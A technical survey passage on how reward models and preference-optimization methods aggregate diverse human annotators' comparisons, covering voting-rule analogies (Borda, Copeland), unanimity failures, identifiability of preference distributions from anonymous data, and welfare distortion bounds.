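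|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The copy takes most of the original's weight, and the other two candidates lose little. The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted win rate, in which a group of similar opponents counts about as much as one opponent. If A, B and C each start with a third of the weight, B and its exact copies split B's third, and B still ranks first.

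The weights don't show whether C should get a third. If its region covers less than a fifth of the space, A wins instead. Halpern and colleagues make the more general point that the developer no longer has to find and remove duplicates, but has to choose an embedding, a measure of distance and a space of possible responses, and the ranking depends on all three.

Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test with descriptions of Paris written by the language model GPT-4o mini. The same model played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art with the standard method, but the scores stayed roughly the same with the weighted method. The researchers built this dataset to demonstrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common harmful duplicates are in real training data.

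### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Some developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's answer. Every win rate then becomes 0% or 100%, and a response's Borda score becomes the share of rivals it beats by majority vote. Copeland's rule ranks options the same way, by their number of majority wins. In the example, A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first and stays first if the developer removes C.

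Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that this version always gives the highest score to a Condorcet winner if there is one. It also reproduces the majority's whole ranking whenever the majority votes are consistent with one. (The labels in the example contain no disagreement at all, so the fit needs a penalty on large scores to stop the gaps growing without limit.)

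Counting majority wins treats a 51% majority the same as unanimity, so the learner loses the information that everyone prefers B to C while 40% object to A. Adding a near-copy of a response can also still change the ranking. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each response has one win. If the developer then adds a slightly worse copy of C, B and C each have two wins and A still has one.

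Xiao and colleagues think something similar helps explain why reward models work well in practice despite the theoretical objections to Borda. Labels are expensive, so usually only one annotator judges each pair, which makes every recorded win rate 0% or 100%. The fitted model then agrees with the majority of recorded labels, as it does with majority voting.

But when each pair has only one label, that label may not match the majority preference in the population. If a different randomly chosen annotator labels each pair in the 60/40 example, A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, since it always beats C and beats A 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so all three responses get the same score. B therefore comes first slightly more often than A. If one annotator ranks all the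 responses to a prompt, as in Ouyang and colleagues' pipeline, the fit reproduces that annotator's ranking, which puts A first 60% of the time.

The argument also treats each prompt separately. A real reward model learns from many similar prompts labelled by different annotators, so its predictions for a given kind of response probably move back towards the population's win rates, which would make it behave more like Borda than Copeland. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", because it results from limited budgets, and they recommend majority labels if developers start to collect several answers per pair. The theorem also requires exactly one label for every pair. Xiao and colleagues note that Noothigattu and colleagues showed in 2020 that the fit can contradict a consistent majority ranking when some pairs have more comparisons than others.

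### When all responses share the same parameters

When each response's score can be set independently, B gets a higher score than C if everyone prefers B to C, because anyone who prefers C to some third response also prefers B to it. This property is called unanimity, or Pareto optimality. Nearly every voting rule has it, but a reward model can violate it because the model computes all its scores with the same parameters and can't adjust one score without changing others.

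Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved this for linear reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). These models describe each response by a fixed list of features and score it with a weighted sum of those features. One way to build such a model is to freeze all but the last layer of a trained language model and fit that layer to the comparisons. They assumed that each annotator also judges responses by a weighted sum of the same features.

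*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes the original counterexample, which has two features. Suppose two-thirds of the annotators want the sum of the features as high as possible, and the rest want the first feature as low as possible.

| Response | Features | Value to the two-thirds | Value to the one-third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
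| X | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | about 0.9 |
| Y | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | about 0.5 |
| Z | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copy of Z | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | just below 0 |

X and Y also have near-copies, so the annotators compare the three kinds of response equally often. The larger group prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and the smaller group has the opposite ranking, so the loss is lowest when the score gap between X and Y equals the gap between Y and Z. The model can achieve this by giving the first feature a weight of about 0.47 and the second a weight close to zero. Everyone prefers the near-copy of Z to Z itself, but the near-copy's first feature is slightly lower, so the model scores it below Z.

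The learner ranks this pair in the wrong order even though it has the unanimous answers. The two responses are so similar that their scores differ very little under any reasonable weights. Correcting the order would therefore barely reduce the loss, and changing the weights enough to do it would noticeably worsen the fit to the disputed pairs.

Hollender and Kraiczy show the same mechanism with one annotator, provided that the weights have a fixed size. Suppose the annotator's value for a response is half the first feature plus the second, and the responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). Their values are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the third response should rank above the second. If the squares of the weights must add up to one, the weights with the lowest loss are about 0.998 and 0.055. They give the responses rewards of 1.0, 0 and −0.09, which puts the third response last. Larger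 gaps between rewards lower the loss, as do correct orders, and the gaps between the first response and the other two are largest when almost all the weight is on the first feature.

Without a limit on the weights, this learner could copy the annotator's weights and multiply them by a huge number, which would make every gap large and in the right direction. When several annotators disagree about whether X is better than Y, a large gap in either direction adds a lot to the loss, so the disputed pairs keep the weights small.

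The theorem covers Bradley–Terry and many other loss functions. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the original proof contains an incorrect value, which can be corrected without affecting the result. The theorem shows only that a failure can occur, and complete agreement is rare in a large group of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when a developer trains a model on a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each principle acts as a voter. A response could then be both more helpful and less harmful than another and still get a lower reward.

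### More flexible models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that models more flexible than the linear one can fail in the same way. Their first result covers rewards that are polynomials of the features, up to any fixed degree $d$. The failure can occur with only three annotators and two features. The counterexample has $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

Hollender and Kraiczy's construction begins with two responses at the same point. They calculate the ideal scores by letting each response take any score, except that these two must share one. They then position the other responses so that a linear reward produces those scores and no other polynomial of the allowed degree does. Finally, they move one of the two identical responses slightly, in a direction that every annotator likes but that lowers the linear reward. If the move is small enough, the best polynomial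 barely changes, so the response that everyone prefers gets a lower score than the other.

A similar proof works for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters have a suitable upper limit. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A large enough model could avoid the problem for any particular set of responses by giving each one its own score, but a language model can write far more responses than any network has parameters.

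### What can restore unanimity

Changing the data can help even if the model stays linear. In each comparison, the difference between the two responses' feature lists has a direction and a length. The direction determines which annotators prefer which response, and the length affects how strongly the comparison influences the model's weights. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if these differences cover all directions evenly and have equal length, a linear model trained with Bradley–Terry or a similar loss respects every unanimous preference, even between responses that nobody has compared. The only other condition is that at least two annotators have different directions of preference.

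The proof relies on the symmetry of the data, which makes the loss from each annotator depend only on the size of the model's weights and the angle between them and the annotator's own weights. For weights of a given size, a smaller angle always means a lower loss. If the model violates a unanimous preference, turning its weights towards the direction that all the annotators prefer reduces the angle with every annotator's weights, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

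The developer can easily make the differences equal in length by rescaling them before calculating the loss. Without that step, unanimity can fail even when the directions are evenly covered. Covering the directions evenly is much harder when responses have hundreds of features, and it may require new comparisons. Ideal data still don't guarantee agreement with majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect, since a rule that always followed the majority would switch completely from one group's view to another's as the first group's share fell from 51% to 49%.

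Another approach is to replace the loss with a different rule, such as leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which Ge, Halpern and colleagues designed. It uses the list of unanimous preferences as well as the majority winner of each pair, because no rule that uses only the majority winners can guarantee that a linear reward will respect every unanimous preference. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the remaining responses from most majority wins to fewest and takes the first one that a linear reward could put there without contradicting the places already filled or any unanimous preference.

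This rule respects unanimity and any consistent majority ranking. But it assumes that some linear reward agrees with all the unanimous preferences, which may be false if annotators don't judge responses by weighted sums of their features. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values of 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings. If everyone likes the middle response best, the rule can't put any response first. It is also slow, because the number of linear programs it may have to solve grows with the square of the number of responses.

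Nasipuri and colleagues avoid the assumption by adding a correction, called slack, to each response's linear reward. A single linear program finds the smallest total slack that ranks every unanimous pair correctly, along with as many majority preferences as possible when some of them form cycles. If no slack is needed, a linear reward is sufficient. New responses have no slack, so only the linear part is useful after training. Their second program therefore adds a penalty for every pair that the linear part alone misranks.

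They tested the methods on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 votes, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers repeatedly sampled 500 of these votes and described each statement with 768 features. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each linear reward put in the wrong order.

| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
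|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24 | 22.71 | 17.51 |
| Smallest slack | 0.65 | 1.91 | 1.59 |
| Smallest slack with penalty | 0.44 | 1.72 | 1.39 |

The first row shows that violations of unanimity occur with real preferences but are uncommon. The difference on majority pairs is harder to interpret because the two new methods, unlike Bradley–Terry, directly aim to agree with majorities, and because the researchers counted errors on the same votes they had used for fitting. With 768 weights and 2,000 statements, a method can match many of those votes without learning anything that would help it rank new statements.

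### Better representations and remaining disagreement

Reward models in practice usually learn their features as well as the weights, and one might expect richer features to solve these problems. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show what they can and can't achieve. Let $p$ be the true share of annotators who prefer one response to another, and let $\tilde p$ be the average of $p$ over all pairs that the features can't tell apart from this one. The model's expected loss, minus the lowest loss possible with perfect knowledge of $p$, splits exactly into two parts:

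$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(r_y-r_z))\big].$$

The first part, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as identical. The second, the agreement cost, arises when no single set of scores can reproduce the win rates between responses that the features still distinguish. Richer features reduce the embedding loss, but they can increase the agreement cost by exposing disagreements that coarser features averaged out.

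Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three responses in a cycle, where each beats the next by two to one. If the features can't distinguish the first response from the third, the win rates based on those features average out to 50%. Equal scores fit these rates perfectly, so the whole error is embedding loss. Features that distinguish all three responses eliminate the embedding loss, but they also reveal the cycle, which the model still fits best by giving every response the same score. The total error is about 0.057 per comparison in both cases, so the better features change the source of the error without reducing it.

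The researchers measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on artificial data, ratings of jokes and types of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The researchers conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse.

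However, if a larger set of features contains all the information in a smaller one, the best possible fit to unlimited data can't get worse, because a learner can ignore the extra features. Any rise in the total error must have another cause, such as limited data or incomplete training. The split is more useful for diagnosis. Once most of the remaining error is agreement cost, a larger network won't remove it, because the annotators' combined preferences don't fit on a single scale. The 60/40 example has an agreement cost because no three scores can reproduce its win rates, even though its majorities don't form a cycle.

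Dong and colleagues also prove that the split holds for direct preference optimization, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. A developer who wants to preserve the disagreement needs a different kind of output. One option is a maximal lottery, which chooses among the responses at random. Another is a separate reward for each annotator, combined using weights that the developer has to justify.

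## What anonymous comparisons reveal about a divided population

A developer can fit a separate reward for each annotator only if the data show who gave each answer. Many preference datasets omit this, and some contain only one answer per person. Even unlimited data of this kind determine only a table of win rates, the share of the population that prefers one option to the other in each pair. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey, including the Borda rule, need only this table. Social choice theorists call such methods C2 rules.

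The table doesn't show how one person's answers combine into a ranking. For five options, it contains 10 win rates, but there are 120 possible rankings, and describing how common each one is takes 119 independent numbers.

### Three populations with the same win rates

Suppose a chatbot has three possible responses, and the annotators fall into two equal camps with opposite rankings. There are three ways this can happen:

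| Half rank the responses | The other half rank them | Everyone's second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C, B, A | B |
| B, A, C | C, A, B | A |
| A, C, B | B, C, A | C |

In all three populations, every pair splits 50–50. But if annotators get a utility of 2 from their favourite response, 1.5 from their second choice and 0 from their last, the shared second choice gives everyone 1.5, while each of the other responses averages 1, so the compromise is better on average and more equal. A method that uses only win rates can't distinguish these populations from each other, or from one whose annotators don't care and answer at random. It has to treat all three alike, so if it always picks B, it misses the compromise in two of them.

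Linking each person's answers to A versus B and B versus C would reveal whether B is the compromise. If it is, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, whereas in the other two populations nobody who prefers A to B does. Asking each person for a favourite among all three responses identifies the compromise even without linked answers, because nobody picks it.

### Noise, lasting disagreement and indecision

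A split vote on a single pair can come from lasting disagreement or from wavering, as in the picnic example. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that annotators have no preference between two responses and flip a fair coin when they have to choose. They define three quantities, counting a choice of X as $+1$, a choice of Y as $-1$ and no preference as 0:

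- $\mu$ is the average answer. If X wins 60% of forced choices, $\mu=0.6-0.4=0.2$.
- $\tau$ is the lasting disagreement, measured as the variance between annotators' own average answers.
- $\alpha$ is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the annotators could say so.

Anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$ but leave every combination of the other two that satisfies

$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

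If X beats Y in 60% of comparisons, the share of annotators with no preference could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Perhaps 60% always prefer X and 40% always prefer Y, or 20% always prefer X and the rest have no preference. Every annotator might also pick X 60% of the time.

Asking the same people twice separates lasting disagreement from other variation. Two different annotators disagree 48% of the time in all three cases. People never contradict their own earlier answers if the population has a stable 60/40 split, but they do so 48% of the time if everyone wavers. The rate of disagreement between annotators minus the rate of self-contradiction always equals $\tau/2$. Repeated questions can't distinguish wavering from indecision, but a "no preference" button measures $\alpha$ directly. A developer needs both repeated questions and the button to determine all three quantities.

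These results require each person's two answers to be independent once their stable views are accounted for. If an annotator remembers the first answer and repeats it, random noise will look like lasting disagreement. It is also optimistic to assume that undecided people choose as if by flipping a fair coin. In the kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, undecided people who had to choose seem to have leaned towards the more popular patient. When this happens, even $\mu$ reflects a mixture of preference and indecision.

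The distinction matters to a developer because averaging makes sense for noise, personalised responses make sense for lasting disagreement, and indecision is a reason to ask more questions. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer choosing among these three reactions. With ordinary comparisons alone, the choices were close to random. Only repeated questions and a "no preference" option together reliably led to the right choice. The simulated populations followed the model exactly. Since the three quantities are specific to each question, a real developer would probably repeat only a small sample of questions.

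### Why win rates don't determine average welfare

Suppose now that everyone has a preference and answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If 65% of annotators prefer X to Y by 2.44 and 35% prefer Y by 5.16, X wins

$$0.65\,\sigma(2.44)+0.35\,\sigma(-5.16)\approx 60\%$$

of the comparisons. But the average advantage of X is $0.65\times2.44-0.35\times5.16=-0.22$, so Y has the higher average utility. If everyone instead preferred X by 0.405, X would also win 60% of the time, and would have the higher average utility. The win rate is therefore consistent with either response being better on average, however many people answer.

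This happens because the logistic curve is almost flat for large utility gaps. If the minority's preference for Y doubled to 10.32, X's average advantage would fall by another 1.8, but its win rate would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with any non-linear relationship between utility gaps and choice probabilities, including when people always choose the option they prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a learner can't, in general, recover the average reward from anonymous preferences, and shows that direct preference optimization also follows the Borda ranking.

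### Recovering the average from one comparison per person

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion by assuming more about people's preferences. As in the linear reward models above, a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's $d$ known features, with the person's weights written $\theta$. For example, if the features are humour and detail, a person with weights (0.8, 0.6) likes both, while a person with weights (−1, 0) dislikes humour and doesn't care about detail. The squares of each person's weights add up to one, so every weight vector has length one.

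The developer can also choose the questions freely. Let $q$ be the difference between the features of two responses, scaled to length one. Ge and colleagues assume that for every direction $q$, the developer can find or write a pair of responses that differ in that direction. If $Q(q)$ is the share of people who prefer the first response, the population's average weights are

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\,q\big],$$

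where $c_d$ is a constant that depends only on the number of features. It is about 0.32 for two features and shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$.

To see why this works, we can imagine asking one person about every direction. They prefer the first response for exactly half the directions, those within 90 degrees of their weights $\theta$. When we average those directions, the components perpendicular to $\theta$ cancel, leaving a multiple of $\theta$. The multiple is the same for everyone, so we can also average over people, even if each person answers only one randomly chosen question. Because utility is a weighted sum, the average weights give the average utility of every response, including responses that nobody has compared.

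### Why this doesn't contradict the 65/35 example

The 65/35 population can satisfy all these assumptions. Suppose X is funnier than Y by 5.16 units and otherwise identical. If the weights on humor and detail are (0.473, 0.881) for the majority and (−1, 0) for the minority, the gaps are 2.44 and 5.16, as required. The population in which everyone prefers X by 0.405 could have weights (0.078, 0.997). X beats Y equally often in both populations, but the results differ for other pairs. If two responses differ only by 5.16 units of detail, the more detailed one wins 82% of the time in the divided population and 99% in the united one. These figures assume Bradley–Terry answers, to which Ge and colleagues prove their results extend. So comparing one pair doesn't determine average welfare, but a full range of comparisons does if the linear model is right.

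The fixed length of the weights is just as important. Suppose people always choose the response they prefer, and the minority's weights are (−10, 0) instead of (−1, 0). Their answers would stay the same, but the population's average weight on humour would drop from −0.04 to −3.2. The model rules this out by giving everyone the same total strength of preference to divide among the features. This assumption is a judgement about how much each person should count, and the comparisons provide no evidence for it. A developer who thinks that some people care more about everything can't use the result to find average welfare.

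Bradley–Terry answers contain some information about the strength of preferences, because people answer less consistently when their preferences are weak. If X and Y differed by only a tenth as much, the gaps would be 0.244 and 0.516, and X would win 49.5% of the comparisons, leaving Y slightly ahead, as it is in average utility. The logistic curve is nearly straight close to zero, so win rates between very similar responses follow average utility even if people's weights differ in length. But it would take about 45,000 answers to distinguish 49.5% from an even split with reasonable confidence, and people would have to notice tiny differences exactly as the formula predicts.

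### Why two comparisons reveal much more than one

Average utility can hide a division among annotators. Suppose half the annotators have weights (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), so they disagree about humour. The two halves give opposite answers, so every question splits evenly. The same happens in a population that disagrees about detail, with weights (0, 1) and (0, −1). A response with one unit of humour and no detail has an average utility of zero in both populations. In the first, however, it gives half the people a utility of 1 and the other half −1, while in the second it gives everyone zero. A developer who wants to avoid inequality therefore needs to know which population it is, but can't find out from single anonymous answers, however many there are.

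Two answers from each person can show whether a population disagrees about humour or about detail. Suppose that in one question the first response is both funnier and more detailed than the second, and in the other the first response is funnier but less detailed. If people disagree about humour, each person chooses the first response both times or neither time, whereas if they disagree about detail, each person chooses it exactly once.

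More generally, let $Q_2(q_1,q_2)$ be the share of people who prefer the first response in both of two questions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta\theta^\top\big]=\frac{1}{c_d^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_1,q_2}\big[Q_2(q_1,q_2)\,q_1q_2^\top\big].$$

The left side is the second moment, a table of the average product of each pair of weights. Together with the average weights, it gives the variance of people's utilities for any response. Similarly, $k$ answers per person give the $k$th moment, the average products of $k$ weights.

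Ge and colleagues then prove that two answers per person are enough to identify every moment, and therefore the whole distribution of weights. The argument separates products of an odd number of weights, such as $\theta_1$ or $\theta_1^3$, from products of an even number. Replacing a person with someone who has the opposite weights flips all their answers and the sign of every odd product. Single answers from many people determine the average of every odd product. Even products such as $\theta_1^4$ don't change when the person is replaced, so single answers can't determine their averages. But every even product is the product of two odd ones, as in $\theta_1^4=\theta_1\times\theta_1^3$. One answer can provide an estimate of $\theta_1$, and another answer from the same person can provide an estimate of $\theta_1^3$. Multiplying the two estimates and averaging over people gives the average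 of $\theta_1^4$.

But the number of people needed can be very large. The table shows how the proven bounds depend on the number of features $d$ and the permitted error $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | Answers per person | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average weights | 1 | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Second moment | 2 | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Fourth moment | 4 | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
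| Fourth moment | 2 | $(d+1)^{14}/\varepsilon^2$ |

With ten features, the factor for the fourth moment is 100 if each person gives four answers and about 380 trillion if each gives two. Both factors are sufficient, but a better method might work with smaller ones.

The average and the second moment are enough for some useful objectives, such as maximising average utility minus a penalty proportional to the standard deviation. The guaranteed error of this objective shrinks only with the square root of $\varepsilon$, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many people. Nash welfare uses the logarithm of utility, which Ge and colleagues approximate by a polynomial. If everyone's utility from a response lies in a known range whose maximum is four times its minimum, two moments give the average logarithm to within 0.04, and four give it to within 0.003. Choosing a small set of responses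 so that each person likes at least one is harder. With ten features, utilities of at most one and a permitted error of 0.1, the proof uses roughly 200 moments.

Having to ask about every direction may be the largest practical obstacle. A language model's responses typically have hundreds or thousands of features, and it isn't clear how to write two sensible responses that differ in one arbitrary direction. Ge and colleagues leave open the case where questions are limited.

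### Choosing the best of three

Showing each person three responses also gives more information. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) also uses a linear model, but it lets the weights have any length and assumes Bradley–Terry noise in people's choices. If each person makes only one choice between two responses, a population that is half $\theta$ and half $-\theta$ again splits evenly on every pair, so the distribution of weights isn't identifiable.

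One choice from each annotator among three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose the responses have 1, 0 and −1 units of humour, and half the annotators put a weight of 2 on humour while the other half put −2. In the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula, each response's chance of being chosen is proportional to the exponential of its utility. The middle response then gets only 12% of the choices, and each of the others gets 44%. If nobody cared about humour, each response would get a third.

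A theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 shows that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of weights, even with one choice per person. It has three further conditions:

- Extremely large weights must be rare enough that the distribution's moments determine it. Normal distributions satisfy this.
- The features of every response must be able to vary in all directions around zero.
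- The responses that people see must be unrelated to their preferences, as they would be if the developer assigned them at random.

Many comparisons from the same person would also work, but in that case Chidambaram and colleagues want to recover each person's weights, which takes at least as many different comparisons as there are features. Recovering only the distribution across the population needs far fewer answers from each person.

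An experiment tested the idea with simulated users, who each made a single choice, picking a phrase that suited their personality. 30% of the users had one personality, 30% had its exact opposite and 40% had a third. An algorithm estimated how likely each user was to belong to each type and trained a separate language model for each type. The table gives the percentage of each type's preferences that the best-matching model predicted correctly.

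| Training data | One personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Users' types known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Choices among three options improved results for the two opposite personalities, but these remained much worse than the results of models trained with known types. Some of the improvement may have occurred simply because a choice among three options contains more information than a choice between two.

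*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which each option has an average utility and people's utilities for different options are correlated, with a joint normal distribution. For example, someone who likes one film usually likes its sequel. In general, infinitely many sets of averages and correlations fit the same win rates. If all the averages are equal, for instance, people split evenly on every pair whatever the correlations are.

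Three options can be ranked in six ways. Adding the same amount to all three utilities changes nobody's choice, so we can represent each person's preferences by a point on a plane, with one slice of the plane for each ranking. The share of people in each slice determines the centre and shape of the normal distribution, except for its overall scale. Options shared between trios then determine the trios' relative scales. The proof calculates the share for each ranking by combining choices among three options with pairwise comparisons. For example, the share of people who rank A, B, C in that order is the share who prefer B to C minus the share whose favourite is B.

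The number of rankings needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that no method can do much better, because each pair of options has to appear often enough. Their bound also contains the factor $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Since $\gamma$ can't exceed 1/6, this factor is at least $4.7\times10^{18}$, so the bound is useful for showing how the number of rankings grows, but not for choosing a sample size.

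In experiments, models predicted a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. On artificial data with equal averages and strong correlations, a model trained on choices among three options was right 79% of the time, while models trained on pairs did no better than chance. The gains on real data were much smaller. On a set of sushi rankings, the model trained on choices among three was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a standard model that ignores correlations. For films, the difference was almost zero. Average popularity explains much of what people choose in these datasets.

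Correlations matter more when a developer has to pick several options. For the best menu of two kinds of sushi, the standard model selected tuna and fatty tuna, which tend to appeal to the same people. The model trained on choices among three options replaced one of them with sea urchin, which is divisive but attracts people who like tuna less. A developer whose chatbot offers several responses would face the same choice.

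### Measuring strength with graded answers and response times

A graded answer records whether a preference is strong. Ge and colleagues model a graded answer as a yes-or-no response to whether the first response is better by more than some threshold. Suppose one response has a unit more humour than another and the threshold is 0.5. Half the people strongly prefer the funnier response in the population that disagrees about humour, while nobody does in the population that disagrees about detail. One graded answer per person is therefore enough to distinguish two populations that ordinary comparisons can't.

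If the questions cover every direction, one graded answer per person identifies the whole distribution of weights for almost every threshold between 0 and 1. At a few isolated thresholds, one of the moments drops out of the equations. Near those thresholds, small sampling errors cause large estimation errors, so there is no general bound yet on the number of people needed. The developer also has to control both the size and direction of the difference between the two responses, and "strongly" has to mean the same thing to everyone. Many preference datasets already record some measure of strength, but annotators may use the same word for very different feelings.

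Response times could provide similar information without an extra question. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of choice. A person accumulates noisy evidence about two options and chooses when the total reaches $b$ or $-b$. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed $v$ equal to the difference in utility, so a stronger preference leads to a faster decision on average. If we ignore the times, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a gap of $2bv$.

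In the 65/35 example, the minority cares more about the difference between X and Y, so with $b=0.5$ it takes on average a little over half as long as the majority to decide. The learner counts each choice of X as a positive number and each choice of Y as a negative one, whose size depends on the response time $t$. The size is close to $b/t-1/b$ for quick answers and close to zero for very slow ones. With $b=0.5$, an answer after 0.05 units of time has size 8, and one after 0.1 units has size 3. Echenique and colleagues prove that the average of these numbers is an unbiased estimate of the average utility difference, whatever the distribution of preferences and even if each person answers only once.

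The learner can estimate $b$ from the fastest answers if everyone has the same $b$ and preference strength is bounded. On artificial data and a dataset of choices between payments at different times, this method did as well as one given the true $b$. A method that used only the choices had a bias that more data didn't remove.

It isn't clear how well this would work for language models. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, and annotators spend much of their time reading, which takes longer for long responses regardless of how much people care. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjusting for time that isn't part of the decision, but the adjustment would probably have to be quite accurate because the fastest answers have the most influence on the estimate.

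### How each method makes people comparable

Every method that recovers average welfare or inequality has to put different people's utilities on a common scale. The table lists the assumption each method uses to do this.

| Data from each person | What unlimited data identify | Source of the common scale |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, in every direction | Average weights | Everyone's weights have the same length |
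| Two comparisons, in every direction | All weights in the population | Everyone's weights have the same length |
| One graded answer, in every direction | All weights in the population | The same length, and the same meaning of "strongly" |
| One choice among three | All weights in the population | Everyone's choices are equally noisy |
| A ranking of three | Averages and correlations, up to a shift and scale | Utilities are jointly normal |
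| One comparison and its response time | Average utility difference | Everyone needs the same amount of evidence |

These assumptions can fail in ways that favour some people over others. An annotator who needs twice as much evidence before deciding takes two to four times as long, so the response-time method would treat this caution as a weak preference and give the annotator less influence. If careful annotators make fewer random errors, a model that assumes equal noise will overestimate how strong their preferences are compared with other people's. A developer could check for the second problem by including some questions with an agreed correct answer, to measure how often each annotator makes mistakes unrelated to the strength of their preferences.

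## Welfare lost to pairwise data, and methods that skip the scalar reward

Many developers have only anonymous pairwise comparisons, and these don't determine which response has the highest average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility a developer with such data might lose by using standard reward learning, direct preference optimization (DPO) or the best possible method.

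In their model, each person $i$ has a utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every response $y$, and answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } z)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(y)-u_i(z))\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the temperature, which sets how reliably people choose the response they prefer. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ that sets the size of the KL penalty. If people choose a response with a utility of 0 over one with a utility of 1 only 1% of the time, $\beta$ is $\log 99$, or about 4.6. $\beta$ is the same for everyone in the model.

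The distortion of a method $f$, given unlimited comparisons, is

$$\text{dist}(f)=\sup_{\text{populations}}\frac{\max_y \text{AvgUtil}(y)}{\text{AvgUtil}(f)}.$$

A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the highest possible average utility, and one with a distortion of 2 achieves half of that in the worst case.

### Why every method loses something

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

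$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is 1.08 for $\beta=1$, 2.34 for $\beta=4.6$ and about 5 for $\beta=10$. The guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent, because their mistakes reveal how strong their preferences are.

The proof uses a population whose answers contain no useful information. Suppose $\beta=4.6$ and 18.7% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The remaining 81.3% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority chooses A 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 39% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons with every other response. The other responses also split evenly with one another, because each person values them equally.

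Every win rate is therefore 50%, and a learner can't tell which response is A. A has an average utility of 0.187, while each of the others has 0.081. If there are many responses, a guess will almost always miss A and reduce average utility by a factor of 2.3. This factor approaches 2.34 as the majority's utility of 0.1 shrinks towards zero and the minority shrinks with it.

If each person answers several questions, a more elaborate method could use the links between each person's answers to find A. The bound still applies to any method, such as the Borda rule, that gives a Condorcet loser no more than an equal share of the probability. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses a majority vote to every other response.

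### How much reward learning can lose

Without a KL penalty, reward learning and DPO always choose the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of this choice is at most $D(\beta)^2$, which is 5.5 for $\beta=4.6$. For large $\beta$, the distortion is at least about $\beta$, twice the best possible value.

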